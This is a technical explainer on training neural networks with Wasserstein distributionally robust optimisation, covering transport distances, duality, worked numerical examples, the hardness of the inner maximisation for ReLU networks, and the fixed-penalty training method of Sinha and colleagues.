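# Training neural networks with Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation: the inner maximisation and its pointwise proxies

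## What does it mean to train a network against a ball of distributions?

Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation is a way to fit a statistical model when the data it will be used on may differ from the sample it is fitted to. It minimises the largest average loss over all data distributions within a chosen distance of the sample, whereas ordinary fitting minimises the average loss on the sample itself. Researchers in operations research developed it for problems such as inventory management and portfolio choice. Since about 2017, others have applied it to neural networks, mainly to defend against shifted data and inputs deliberately altered to cause errors.

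### What ordinary training leaves open

A network with parameters θ receives a data point z, in most applications a pair of an input x and a label y. The loss L(θ, z) is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. With n training points z_1, …, z_n, ordinary training (textbooks call it empirical risk minimisation) solves

min_θ (1/n) Σ_i L(θ, z_i).

The same problem has a second form that makes the later steps easier. Let the reference distribution ρ0 place probability 1/n on each training point, and write E_ρ0 for the expected value when z follows ρ0. The average above is then E_ρ0[L(θ, z)]. (In theoretical work ρ0 sometimes stands for the unknown population behind the sample instead.)

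The sum includes the loss at only n points, which causes problems even when new data come from the same source as the old. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019) explain why in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*. For parameters fixed in advance, the average loss on a random sample is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss. But training chooses θ after seeing the sample, and so adapts it to the sample's accidents. The minimum training loss is therefore, on average, no higher than the lowest expected loss that any θ can achieve, while the fitted model's expected loss is never below that value. This gap is known as the optimizer's curse in decision analysis and as overfitting in machine learning.

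*Representation-Aware Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) notes that the ordinary objective is unstable on small samples and generalises poorly when the deployment distribution differs from the one that produced the data. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, raise a third problem, deliberate attack. Changes to an image that a person can hardly see may lead a network to misclassify it, which is serious if the network steers a car or looks for tumours.

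Formally, sampling error, drift and attack all expose the network to a distribution ρ that is close but not equal to ρ0. The term "close" still needs a definition.

### The distance between two distributions

The Wasserstein distance measures how much work it takes to turn one distribution into another by moving probability mass around. Its basic ingredient is the coupling. A coupling π of ρ0 and ρ is a joint distribution of a pair (z, z′) in which z on its own follows ρ0 and z′ on its own follows ρ. One can read it as a transport plan, since it specifies how much of the mass at z goes to z′. If moving a unit of mass from z to z′ costs ‖z − z′‖^q, for some norm ‖·‖ and some order q ≥ 1, the distance is

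W_q(ρ, ρ0) = ( min over couplings π of E_π[‖z − z′‖^q] )^(1/q).

A small example on the number line shows the mechanics (own calculation). Let ρ0 put mass 1/2 at 0 and 1/2 at 3, and let ρ put mass 1/2 at 1 and 1/2 at 5. Every coupling has one free number t, the mass that goes from 0 to 1. The rest of the mass at 0, which is 1/2 − t, must go to 5. To make the totals come out right, 3 must then send 1/2 − t to 1 and t to 5. For q = 1 the cost of the plan is

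1·t + 5·(1/2 − t) + 2·(1/2 − t) + 2·t = 3.5 − 4t,

which is smallest at t = 1/2, where it equals 1.5. So W_1 = 1.5. For q = 2 the cost is 14.5 − 24t, the best plan is the same, and W_2 is the square root of 2.5, about 1.58.

W_2 is larger than W_1 because a higher order gives more weight to long moves. As q grows without bound, W_q tends to a distance W_∞ that depends only on the longest move in the plan, however little mass makes that move (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024, *Distributionally Robust Optimization*). In the example, W_∞ is 2, the length of the step from 3 to 5.

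### The distributional objective

The Wasserstein ball of radius ε around ρ0 is the set of all distributions ρ on the data space with W_q(ρ, ρ0) ≤ ε. Training against this ball means solving

min_θ max { E_ρ[L(θ, z)] : W_q(ρ, ρ0) ≤ ε }.

Strictly, the maximum should be a supremum, because a worst distribution may not exist. The objective here is distributional, and the inner maximisation is the search for the worst ρ with θ held fixed. The literature often describes the problem as a game in which the trainer picks θ, then an imaginary adversary sees θ and picks ρ. When ε = 0, the adversary has only one ρ to pick, so the problem reduces to ordinary training.

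If the distribution of future data lies inside the ball, its expected loss cannot exceed the inner maximum. The robust training loss is then an upper bound on the true loss, whereas the ordinary training loss tends to underestimate it. The radius must be large enough for the ball to contain the future distribution, but too large a radius may make the bound too loose to be useful.

Other measures of discrepancy also produce a ball. The best known is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the expected value under ρ of log(ρ/ρ0), which is infinite whenever ρ gives positive probability to a region where ρ0 gives none. If ρ0 is the empirical distribution of the training sample, every distribution in a Kullback-Leibler ball around it puts all its probability on the n training points. The adversary can therefore give hard examples more weight but cannot add new ones. In the calculation above, ρ is infinitely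 far from ρ0 in this sense, and would be even if its points lay at 0.001 and 3.001.

A Wasserstein ball of any positive radius contains distributions that move some mass to any point in the data space, but the greater the distance, the less mass can move. Moving a share s of the mass over a distance D gives a distribution at most s^(1/q)·D away, so a radius of ε allows a share of (ε/D)^q to move that far. With ε = 0.1 and D = 10, this is 1 per cent of the mass for q = 1 and 0.01 per cent for q = 2 (own calculation). This is why Kuhn and colleagues say in their 2019 tutorial that Wasserstein models can account for "black swans", rare and ruinous outcomes that no training sample resembles. For image data, it is probably more important that the ball allows for ordinary new photographs, because a photograph that a network receives in use is almost never identical, pixel by pixel, to one in the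 training set.

The Kullback-Leibler ball still has uses. Sinha and colleagues note that divergences of this type work well when the set of possible data points stays fixed. This is roughly true of a hospital whose mix of patients changes from year to year.

### The pointwise objective beside it

Ordinary adversarial training, the usual defence against altered inputs, does not mention distributions at all. It gives each data point its own small neighbourhood and trains on the worst point in it:

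min_θ E_ρ0[ max { L(θ, z′) : ‖z′ − z‖ ≤ ε } ].

In *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Regularized Robust Optimization*, Piat, Fadili and colleagues compare this pointwise objective with the distributional one and study how far it can replace the distributional objective. The formulas differ only slightly, in that the pointwise one takes the maximum inside the expected value, one point at a time.

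In terms of what the adversary may do, the difference is larger. The pointwise adversary may move every point by at most ε and cannot save on one point to spend more on another. The distributional adversary has a single budget for the whole data set. Suppose that it shifts each training point z_i by some displacement δ_i. Then Kuhn and colleagues show in the same tutorial that the constraint W_q ≤ ε becomes

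(1/n) Σ_i ‖δ_i‖^q ≤ ε^q,

a limit on the average, which leaves the adversary free to neglect most points and push a few of them a long way. It may even split the mass of a single point and send the pieces to different places.

Suppose a network classifies 100 images correctly, each at distance 0.3 from the nearest input that it gets wrong, and the loss counts errors (own calculation). With ε = 0.1, the pointwise adversary causes no errors, because it can move each image by at most 0.1. For the distributional adversary with q = 2, only the sum of the squared distances is limited, to 100 × 0.1² = 1. Moving one image to a misclassified input uses 0.3² = 0.09 of this, so 11 images can be misclassified. With q = 1, the distances can add up to 10 and each image uses 0.3, so 33 images can be misclassified. Moving part of the mass of one more image brings the error rates to 11.1 and 33.3 per cent.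 *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) focuses on this quantity, the worst error rate over a Wasserstein ball, and likewise describes evaluating it as finding how much probability mass can reach misclassified inputs within the transport constraint.

The distributional adversary can do anything the pointwise adversary can, because if no displacement exceeds ε, the average of their q-th powers cannot exceed ε^q. At equal ε, the distributional objective is therefore at least as large as the pointwise one. How much larger it is depends on the loss, and the example is a harsh case because its loss jumps from 0 to 1. It still shows that the same ε represents different threats in the two problems, and that a network can be perfectly safe against the pointwise adversary but vulnerable to the distributional one. *Flow-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) makes the related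 claim that the solution of a W_2 problem disrupts a fixed classifier's decisions more effectively than a pointwise attack.

The adversaries also differ in what they know. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021), the norm-bounded adversary sees the model and the individual data point before choosing a perturbation, whereas the adversary who shifts the distribution sees the model and the training distribution. Someone who tampers with a single photograph is an adversary of the first kind. A change of camera or season seems closer to the second, although such a change need not be the worst shift available.

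The distinction disappears when the order q is infinite. W_∞ counts only the longest move, so a radius of ε again means that no mass may travel further than ε, and the adversary can't move some mass less in order to move other mass further. *Adversarial flows* (2024) proves that the adversarial training problem is equivalent to a distributional problem with a transport distance of this kind. Adversarial training is therefore at the q = ∞ end of a scale, and the lower q is, the further the adversary can move some of the mass by moving the rest less.

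### What the radius and the ground cost stand for

Researchers interpret ε in two ways, and it is not always clear which one a paper uses. In statistics, ε is an allowance for estimation error, the largest distance between the sample and the population that the trainer wants to guard against. The appropriate value then shrinks as the sample grows, but slowly when the data have many dimensions. In the security literature, ε is the strength of an attack, and more data do not reduce it.

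On either reading, ε can be converted into units of loss. If the loss changes by at most K per unit of distance, then moving mass a distance r raises its loss by at most K·r. The average distance moved is at most ε, so the inner maximum exceeds the ordinary training loss by at most K·ε. For a deep network, K may be very large, which would make the bound loose.

A value of ε means little without the ground cost, which is the transport cost of moving a unit of mass from z to z′. Changing every pixel of a 28 by 28 greyscale image by 0.01 is a move of length 0.01 in the maximum norm, which records the largest change to any pixel, but 0.01 × √784 = 0.28 in the Euclidean norm (own calculation). Conventions for the radius also differ. Sinha and colleagues typically use a squared norm as the cost and do not take the square root at the end, so a radius of 0.01 in their paper corresponds to ε = 0.1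 here.

The ground cost need not come from a norm. If every move costs 1 regardless of its length, the transport cost becomes the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. This distance ignores how near one image is to another. Sinha and colleagues assign infinite cost to any move that changes the label, so the adversary can change only the inputs. They point out that the same method can restrict it to a small patch of an image.

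Fixing the labels is the natural choice for attacks, where the altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat. But if no mass can move between labels, every distribution in the ball has the same class proportions as the training set, whatever the value of ε. If 30 per cent of the scans in a training set show a tumour, the distribution at a clinic where the figure is 5 per cent lies outside every such ball, while a Kullback-Leibler ball of radius 0.21 contains a reweighted sample with that proportion (own calculation). With a finite penalty on label changes, the adversary can alter the proportions, but it can also attach wrong labels to familiar inputs, which may or may not be a threat worth training against.

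### From stock-keeping to neural networks

Gaspard Monge founded the theory of transport in 1781 and Leonid Kantorovich gave it its modern form in 1942, long before it was used in training. The study of robust decisions under an uncertain distribution began separately. The 2024 survey by Kuhn and colleagues traces it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on the newsvendor, a trader who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. For decades most research followed Scarf in describing the uncertainty through moments. But very different distributions can share the same moments, so the worst case may be one that the data make implausible.

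The remedy was to use balls around a reference distribution. Georg Pflug and David Wozabal studied the transport version in 2007 for portfolios with finitely many possible outcomes. The first extensions to continuous outcomes led to non-convex problems that required global optimisation. In 2018, papers by Peyman Mohajerin Esfahani and Daniel Kuhn and by Chaoyue Zhao and Yongpei Guan showed that many of these problems can be reformulated exactly as finite convex programs. Simple machine-learning models gave neat results. For logistic regression, for instance, the worst-case loss over a W_1 ball equals the training loss plus ε times the steepest slope of the loss, so robust training is a form of regularisation, the practice of penalising complicated models.

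Such reformulations require a limited class of convex losses, so they do not apply to neural networks. Sinha and colleagues, who brought the Wasserstein ball to deep learning in 2017, judged the problem with an arbitrary radius intractable for deep networks. They replaced the prescribed radius with a fixed penalty on transport.

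## Why is the worst case over distributions hard to compute, and what does duality remove?

The inner maximisation over distributions has no local maxima that are not global, because its objective is linear and its feasible set is convex. The objective E_ρ[L(θ, z)] is linear in ρ because the expected loss under an equal mixture of two distributions is the average of their expected losses. The feasible set is convex because, if ρ0 can be turned into ρ_a and into ρ_b with a transport cost of at most ε^q each, applying each transport plan to half of the mass produces the equal mixture of ρ_a and ρ_b with a transport cost of at most ε^q. Neither property depends on the shape of L, so both hold however deep the network is.

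The worst case over distributions is hard to compute because the unknown is a probability measure on the data space, which no finite list of numbers can describe. In their 2024 survey, Kuhn and colleagues call the search for this measure "nature's subproblem" and regard it as what distinguishes distributionally robust optimisation from deterministic, stochastic and ordinary robust optimisation. Piat and colleagues describe a trade-off between the distributional problem, which is linear but infinite-dimensional, and the pointwise problem, which has only m dimensions but is generally not concave.

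### Why a fixed set of candidate points does not help

An obvious remedy is to choose N candidate points a_1, …, a_N at random and let mass move only to them. Write w_ij for the mass that goes from training point z_i to candidate a_j. The problem is then to maximise Σ w_ij L(θ, a_j), subject to

Σ_j w_ij = 1/n for every i, Σ_ij w_ij ‖a_j − z_i‖^q ≤ ε^q, w_ij ≥ 0.

This is a finite linear program with nN variables and n + 1 constraints, not counting the sign conditions. The candidates should include the training points, so that mass can stay where it is. Standard software solves the program and gives a good answer for data with two or three coordinates.

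The linear program is useless for images because it can find a damaging input only if one of its candidate points lies nearby. In m dimensions, the distance from a typical location to the nearest of N random points shrinks only like N^(−1/m). *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2019) cites a theorem of Fournier and Guillin with the same exponent. Under that theorem, the empirical distribution of N random draws approaches the distribution they come from at the rate N^(−1/m) in Wasserstein distance, where m counts the features and the label.

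Placing the candidates more cleverly would not change the exponent, as a volume argument shows (own calculation). Let the data space be the unit cube in m dimensions, with distance measured in the maximum norm. The points within distance r of one candidate fill a volume of at most (2r)^m, so N candidates can come within r of every point only if N(2r)^m ≥ 1, which means r ≥ ½N^(−1/m). With m = 2 and a million candidates, r could be as small as 0.0005. With m = 784, as for a 28 by 28 image, a single candidate at the centre is within 0.5 of every point, and a million candidates can reduce this distance to 0.491 at best. Halving it to 0.25 would take 2^784 candidates, about 10^236.

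If the loss changes by at most K per unit of distance, the error in the loss can be as large as K times this gap. Drawing the candidates close to each training point makes the gap proportional to the size of the neighbourhood, but the exponent is still −1/m. Allowing fewer distributions can only lower the maximum, so the restricted problem makes a network look safer than it is.

### Strong duality, step by step

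Duality removes the need for candidate points. It replaces the limit on transport with a penalty γ ≥ 0 per unit of transport cost, then minimises over γ.

Start with any ρ in the ball. Since W_q(ρ, ρ0)^q ≤ ε^q, adding the unspent budget times γ cannot lower the value:

E_ρ[L(θ, z)] ≤ γε^q + { E_ρ[L(θ, z)] − γ W_q(ρ, ρ0)^q }.

The right-hand side can only grow if ρ may now range over all distributions, inside the ball or not. This removes the constraint.

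Next, write out the transport cost as the smallest value of E_π[‖z′ − z‖^q] over couplings π. It has a minus sign in front of it, so the smallest cost gives the largest value, and the expression in braces equals the maximum over couplings of

E_π[ L(θ, z′) − γ‖z′ − z‖^q ].

Maximising over ρ as well means maximising over every plan that starts from ρ0, with no condition on where the mass ends up. No budget links one starting point to another any more. The best plan therefore sends the mass at each z to the destination that is best for that z alone, and the maximum is E_ρ0[φ_γ(θ, z)], where

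φ_γ(θ, z) = max over z′ of { L(θ, z′) − γ‖z′ − z‖^q }

is the penalised surrogate. Hence, for every γ ≥ 0,

worst-case expected loss ≤ γε^q + E_ρ0[φ_γ(θ, z)].

Textbooks call this inequality weak duality. It says that any price gives an upper bound.

Proving strong duality, which means that the best multiplier gives equality, takes one more idea. *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022) gives the shortest proof, which treats the worst case as a function of the budget. Let v(b) be the largest expected loss over distributions whose transport cost from ρ0 is at most b, so the worst case we want is v(ε^q). A larger budget allows every distribution that a smaller one does, so v does not decrease. It is also concave, by the mixing argument from the start of this section, because an equal mixture of two plans with costs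 b_1 and b_2 costs at most the average of b_1 and b_2 and achieves the average of the two losses.

At any b > 0, a finite concave function equals the lowest value among the straight lines that lie nowhere below its graph. Take lines of slope γ. To stay above v everywhere, such a line needs an intercept of at least the largest value of v(b) − γb over all budgets b. But choosing a budget and then the worst distribution within it, at a charge of γ per unit, is the penalised problem just solved, so the smallest possible intercept is E_ρ0[φ_γ(θ, z)]. The lowest line of slope γ therefore has height γb + E_ρ0[φ_γ(θ, z)] at b. Taking the lowest over all slopes and setting b = ε^q gives

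max { E_ρ[L(θ, z)] : W_q(ρ, ρ0) ≤ ε } = min over γ ≥ 0 of { γε^q + E_ρ0[φ_γ(θ, z)] }.

The optimal γ is the slope of v at ε^q, the rate at which the worst-case loss increases with the transport budget.

### When the equality holds

Duality holds under mild conditions. Zhang and colleagues allow any measurable loss whose expected value under ρ0 is not minus infinity, and any non-negative transport cost that is zero when a point does not move. They also require the interchangeability principle, under which finding the best transport plan on average gives the same value as finding the best destination for each point and then averaging. This requirement raises questions of measurability for a general ρ0, but it poses no difficulty for n training points, because the plan then consists of n separate choices.

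Earlier proofs needed stronger assumptions. According to Zhang and colleagues' comparison, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn required a piecewise concave loss, and Zhao and Guan a bounded loss on a compact convex set. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, dropped concavity and convexity and required only that the loss be upper semicontinuous, meaning that it never jumps upwards as one moves away from a point. This matters for deep learning because no version at this level of generality requires L to be convex or concave in any variable. The loss of a ReLU network, whose units compute max(0, t), is continuous, so it meets the semicontinuity condition despite its kinks.

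The dual formula requires a positive radius ε. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with data that all lie at the origin and a loss that is 0 there and 1 elsewhere. The worst case is 0 at ε = 0 but 1 at any positive ε, since all the mass can then move a tiny distance. The dual formula is continuous in the radius, so it wrongly gives 1 at ε = 0.

On an unbounded data space, the worst case can be infinite if the loss grows too fast. Yue, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2020) prove in *On Linear Optimization over Wasserstein Balls* that, for an upper semicontinuous loss, the worst case over a W_q ball is finite exactly when the loss grows no faster than a constant times distance to the power q. Squared error on the real line fails this condition for a W_1 ball. If all the data are at 0, moving a share ε/D of the mass to D contributes (ε/D)·D² = εD to the expected loss, which has no upper limit as D grows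 (own calculation). Pixel values lie between fixed limits, so the problem doesn't arise for images.

### A worked example

A one-dimensional example (my own calculation) shows both sides of the equality. Let L(z) = z² on [−1, 1], put all the data at 0, and set ε = 0.1.

For q = 1 the constraint is E_ρ|z| ≤ 0.1. On this interval z² ≤ |z|, so the expected loss cannot exceed 0.1. Moving a tenth of the mass from 0 to one endpoint attains this bound, so the W_1 worst case is 0.1. Every worst-case distribution keeps 0.9 of the mass at 0 and puts the rest at one or both endpoints, because z² = |z| only at these points and the constraint must hold with equality.

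For q = 2 the constraint is E_ρ[z²] ≤ 0.01. The left-hand side is the expected loss, so the W_2 worst case is 0.01. Many distributions attain it. We can get one by moving all the mass to 0.1, as the pointwise adversary would, and another by moving one hundredth of the mass to an endpoint.

In the dual, the surrogate at 0 is the largest value of z² − γ|z| for q = 1, and of (1 − γ)z² for q = 2. In both cases the maximum lies at 0 or at an endpoint, so φ_γ = max(0, 1 − γ). The dual objective is therefore 0.1γ + max(0, 1 − γ) for q = 1 and 0.01γ + max(0, 1 − γ) for q = 2.

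| γ | Surrogate φ_γ at 0 | Dual objective, q = 1 | Dual objective, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.505 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.109 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

Both columns reach their minimum at γ = 1, where they equal the primal values 0.1 and 0.01. The other rows give valid but looser upper bounds. For q = 2, setting γ 10 per cent too high raises the bound by a tenth, but setting it 10 per cent too low makes the bound almost eleven times as large.

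The method of random candidates would have worked well here because m = 1. The largest absolute value among N uniform draws from the interval averages N/(N + 1), so for q = 1 the restricted worst case is about 0.1·N/(N + 1), or about 0.09 with nine candidates.

### The shape of a worst distribution

The example has one data location and, for q = 1, a worst distribution on two points. More generally, if ρ0 consists of n training points and a worst distribution exists, some worst distribution is supported on at most n + 1 points.

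In their proof, Yue and colleagues write the inner problem as a linear program over transport plans. It has n equality constraints, one for the mass leaving each training point, and one inequality constraint for the budget. A linear program of this form has an optimal solution with no more non-zero entries than constraints, even with infinitely many variables. Some optimal plan therefore has at most n + 1 non-zero entries, each sending mass from one training point to one destination. Each training point needs at least one entry, even if its mass stays in place, so at most one training point needs two destinations.

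Gao and Kleywegt also show that, at the optimal multiplier γ*, each training point sends its mass to a point that maximises L(θ, z′) − γ*‖z′ − z_i‖^q. One training point may have two such maximisers and split its mass between them. Their proof constructs this distribution by mixing two plans, one for a multiplier just below γ*, where the maximisers are too far away for the budget, and one for a multiplier just above, where they are too near. The proportions are chosen so that the average of ‖z′ − z_i‖^q equals the budget. In the z² example with q = 1, any multiplier below 1 sends all the mass to the endpoints, a distance of 1, and any multiplier above 1 leaves it at 0. Mixing these plans in the proportions 0.1 and 0.9 gives an average distance of 0.1, which is the budget.

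The 100 images in the previous section fit the same description, since the adversary split only one of them for q = 2. Moving an image has a transport cost of 0.09 and adds one error, so the optimal multiplier is 1/0.09, or about 11.1. The dual value is then 11.1 × 0.01, or about 0.111, which is the same error rate as before (own calculation).

A worst distribution need not exist. On an unbounded space, the adversary may be able to keep increasing the expected loss by moving less mass further away. Take L(z) = z²/(1 + |z|) on the real line, with the data at 0 and q = 1. Moving a share ε/D of the mass to distance D gives an expected loss of εD/(1 + D), which approaches ε as D grows but never reaches it (own calculation). Yue and colleagues show that a worst distribution does exist if the loss grows more slowly than distance raised to some power below q, or if the data space is bounded.

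The worst case needs only n + 1 support points, so random candidates fail because of their locations rather than their number. Duality turns finding the right locations into a separate search around each training point.

### What is left to compute

For n training points the distributional objective is now

min over γ ≥ 0 of { γε^q + (1/n) Σ_i φ_γ(θ, z_i) }.

Duality removes the unknown measure. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Wasserstein Balls with i.i.d. Structure* (2025) is one of the papers to point out that the infinite-dimensional problem becomes a problem in a single scalar, provided that one can compute the average surrogate. For fixed θ, the expression in braces is convex in γ, so finding the best γ would be routine if each evaluation took little compute. However, each evaluation requires n maximisations over inputs.

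With a linear model and a suitable convex loss, the inner maximisation has a closed form. Suppose the model predicts y by the inner product of θ and x, the loss is the absolute error, labels cannot change, x may be any vector, and q = 1. Moving x by a distance r raises the loss by at most r‖θ‖_*, where ‖·‖_* is the dual norm (for Euclidean distance, the Euclidean norm again). In the right direction, and far enough out, each further unit of distance adds exactly ‖θ‖_*. If γ ≥ ‖θ‖_*, the increase in loss never exceeds the penalty for moving, so the surrogate equals the ordinary loss. If γ is smaller, the increase can exceed the penalty by any amount, so the surrogate is infinite. The minimum is therefore at γ = ‖θ‖_*, and the worst case is the training loss plus ε‖θ‖_*. With Euclidean distance, θ = (3, 4) and ε = 0.1, the added term is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 (own calculation). Training then needs no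 search over inputs or γ, and the objective is convex in θ.

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues derive convex programs of this kind for linear regression and classification with many common losses, and extend them to kernel methods, which are linear in a transformed version of the inputs. However, they note that robust logistic regression becomes intractable when the ball contains only distributions on a compact set, although Luo and Mehrotra's decomposition algorithm can still handle it. The closed form above depends on being able to move x arbitrarily far, which is impossible when the inputs are bounded.

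When the loss is concave in the data, the search at each training point is a concave maximisation, which gradient ascent solves. Gao and Kleywegt show that, for such a loss, the adversary gains nothing by splitting mass when the data space and the transport cost are both convex. If the loss is instead the maximum of a few concave pieces, one can search each piece separately and keep the best result. The output of a ReLU network has this form in principle, since it is piecewise linear, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

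For neural networks, the same argument gives only the bound from the previous section, the training loss plus Kε, which for q = 1 is the dual value at γ = K. So Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues offer only an approximation for feed-forward networks, which is ordinary training with a convex regularisation term, and a tight answer requires carrying out the search.

### How hard the search is for a ReLU network

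Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation in a box, with separate limits on each coordinate, is NP-hard for feed-forward ReLU networks. A fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem would also give fast algorithms for many other problems for which decades of research have found none. Sinha and colleagues attribute the result essentially to Katz and colleagues, who work on verifying neural networks.

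The reduction starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true-or-false variables makes every clause in a list true, where each clause joins three variables or their negations by "or". Katz and colleagues showed that a method for deciding whether some allowed perturbation raises the loss to a given level b could be used a modest number of times to solve any 3-SAT instance. Computing the maximum loss and comparing it with b is one such method, so the maximisation is at least as hard as 3-SAT.

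A small construction shows how a network can encode a formula (own calculation). Give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Represent the clause "x_1 or x_2 or not x_3" by

1 − max(0, x_3 − x_1 − x_2).

For inputs of 0 and 1, this term equals 1 except when x_1 = x_2 = 0 and x_3 = 1, the one assignment that makes the clause false. Fractional inputs could also make every clause term equal 1 without representing a true/false assignment, so for each variable we add max(0, 2x − 1) + max(0, 1 − 2x), which equals |2x − 1| and reaches 1 only at x = 0 and x = 1. With k clauses and v variables, the sum of all the terms is at most k + v, and it reaches this bound exactly when some assignment satisfies the whole formula. The network that computes this sum has a single hidden layer with k + 2v units, and an algorithm that can maximise its output over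 the box can solve 3-SAT.

The construction also suggests how gradient methods fail. The terms for the variables push each input towards the nearer of 0 and 1, so gradient ascent tends to end in a nearby corner of the box, which may not be the best of the 2^v corners.

The theorem concerns maximising the loss over a box, whereas the dual needs the penalised surrogate. If the data space is a box and the penalty γ is 0, the surrogate is the maximum loss over that box, so a method that computed the surrogate for every network and every γ would also solve the hard problem. A large γ can make the search easier, which is why Sinha and colleagues use smooth networks and large penalties.

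NP-hardness concerns the worst instances, and a network trained on photographs need not be one of them. In practice, gradient attacks often find very damaging inputs, but they do not prove that nothing worse exists. The dual gives an upper bound on the worst case for any γ if the surrogates are exact. If the search stops at a local maximum below the global one, the surrogate is too small, and the computed value may fall below the true worst case without any indication that it has.

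ReLU networks with one hidden layer appear to avoid this difficulty. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Shallow Convex Neural Networks*, Pallage and Lesage-Landry (2024) train these networks to a global optimum against a W_1 ball by solving an exact, tractable convex program. They build on Pilanci and Ergen's (2020) result that training such a network is equivalent to solving a convex problem, and they apply the method to forecasting the hourly energy use of non-residential buildings.

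This seems to conflict with the construction above, which also has only one hidden layer. The likely explanation is that the convex form of the network fixes in advance which units are active at which training points. A network whose units cannot switch on or off is linear, so the robust problem resembles the linear one. The 3-SAT network is hard because its units switch as the input moves. If this explanation is right, the adversary in the convex program differs somewhat from one that alters raw inputs to a trained network. Either way, the method is limited to shallow networks.

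### The price that links all the data points

The other remaining difficulty is γ. For a given price the n searches are independent, but the right price depends on all of them. The slope of the dual objective in γ is

ε^q − (1/n) Σ_i ‖z_i* − z_i‖^q,

where z_i* is the best destination for z_i at that price. At the optimum the average transport cost matches the budget, unless the optimal price is zero or, as in the z² example, the cost jumps past the budget at γ*. To check whether a price is right, one has to solve the search for every point in the training set. Each update of θ changes the destinations, and with them the best price.

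Piat and colleagues consider finding γ by bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval of candidate values, but they object that this needs extra smoothness and a new solution for θ at every trial value. Since θ and γ both minimise the same expression, stochastic gradient descent can update them together, one data point at a time, but the updates to γ can be erratic. In the z² example with q = 1, the slope is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 at any γ below 1 and 0.1 at any γ above it, so the updates push γ back and forth across the optimum (own calculation). They also carry γ towards low values, where the search over inputs is hardest.

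One can instead return to the original budget and forbid splits, so that the adversary chooses one displaced point z_i′ for each z_i, with an average transport cost of at most ε^q. Piat and colleagues quote a bound showing that forbidding splits lowers the maximum by at most a constant divided by n. In the example with 100 images, the error rate falls from 11.1 to 11 per cent. But the shared budget ties all the displacements together, so the adversary must search mn dimensions instead of m. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels, that is about 47 million variables for a single value of θ (own calculation).

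Sinha and colleagues fix the weight of the transport penalty. This removes both the budget shared across data points and the need to find the right weight, leaving a separate search at each point.

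## When does fixing the transport penalty make the inner problem solvable?

With γ fixed, training minimises (1/n) Σ_i φ_γ(θ, z_i) over θ, and the problem contains no radius. For a general network, the maximisation inside each surrogate is still non-concave. Sinha and colleagues observed that the penalty term curves downwards in every direction, so a large enough γ outweighs any upward curvature of a smooth loss.

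### The curvature condition

Let H be a constant that limits how fast the slope of the loss changes with the input:

‖∇_z L(θ, z′) − ∇_z L(θ, z″)‖ ≤ H‖z′ − z″‖.

Along any straight line through the data space, the second derivative of the loss is then at most H. With q = 2 and Euclidean distance, the second derivative of the penalty γ‖z′ − z‖² along the same line is exactly 2γ. The function that the adversary maximises, L(θ, z′) − γ‖z′ − z‖², therefore has a second derivative of at most H − 2γ. If

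γ > H/2,

this number is negative everywhere and the function is strongly concave with modulus λ = 2γ − H, meaning that it curves downwards by at least λ in every direction. It has exactly one maximiser and no other local maximum where gradient ascent could get stuck. Sinha and colleagues write the condition as γ > H because they assume only that the transport cost has a curvature of at least 1, as half the squared distance does.

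Whether a large enough γ makes the inner problem concave depends on the transport cost. For q = 1, the penalty has no curvature along straight lines leaving z, so no γ is large enough. For q above 2, the penalty has no curvature at z itself, so any upward curvature of the loss there destroys concavity. The squared maximum norm also fails, because changing a pixel that is not the most changed one leaves the penalty the same. Sinha and colleagues offer only a heuristic for that norm. In practice, the guarantee applies to W_2 balls with Euclidean distance.

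### The training loop

Each training step has three parts:

1. Draw a training point z and set z′ = z.
2. Move z′ by gradient ascent on L(θ, z′) − γ‖z′ − z‖², changing the input but not the label.
3. Take one gradient descent step on θ, using the loss at z′.

In the third part, we can differentiate with respect to θ while holding the maximiser z* fixed, even though z* depends on θ, because at an interior maximiser a small change in z′ has no first-order effect on the function being maximised. A similar argument covers maximisers on the boundary. The penalty does not contain θ, so the gradient of the surrogate is ∇_θ L(θ, z*). Without strong concavity, two equally good maximisers could give different gradients, and the surrogate would have a kink in θ.

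The number of ascent steps the second part needs depends on how far γ lies above the threshold. With a step size of 1/(2γ), each step multiplies the distance to the maximiser by at most H/(2γ) (own calculation). At twice the threshold this factor is 1/2, and the 15 steps that Sinha and colleagues use in most of their experiments cut the distance by a factor of about 33,000. At 10 per cent above the threshold the factor is 0.91, and 15 steps may leave 24 per cent of the distance. Training with their implementation took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as with other adversarial methods.

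The convergence theorem for the whole loop needs a few more constants. Let F(θ) be the expected surrogate, G the gap between its starting value and its lowest value, σ² a bound on the variance of its stochastic gradients, and δ the amount by which each inner search may fall short of the maximum. Let A and B limit how fast the parameter gradient of the loss changes with θ and with the input. After T steps of a suitable constant size, with T large enough,

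average of E‖∇F(θ_t)‖² ≤ 4σ √(SG/T) + 4B²δ/λ, where S = A + B²/λ.

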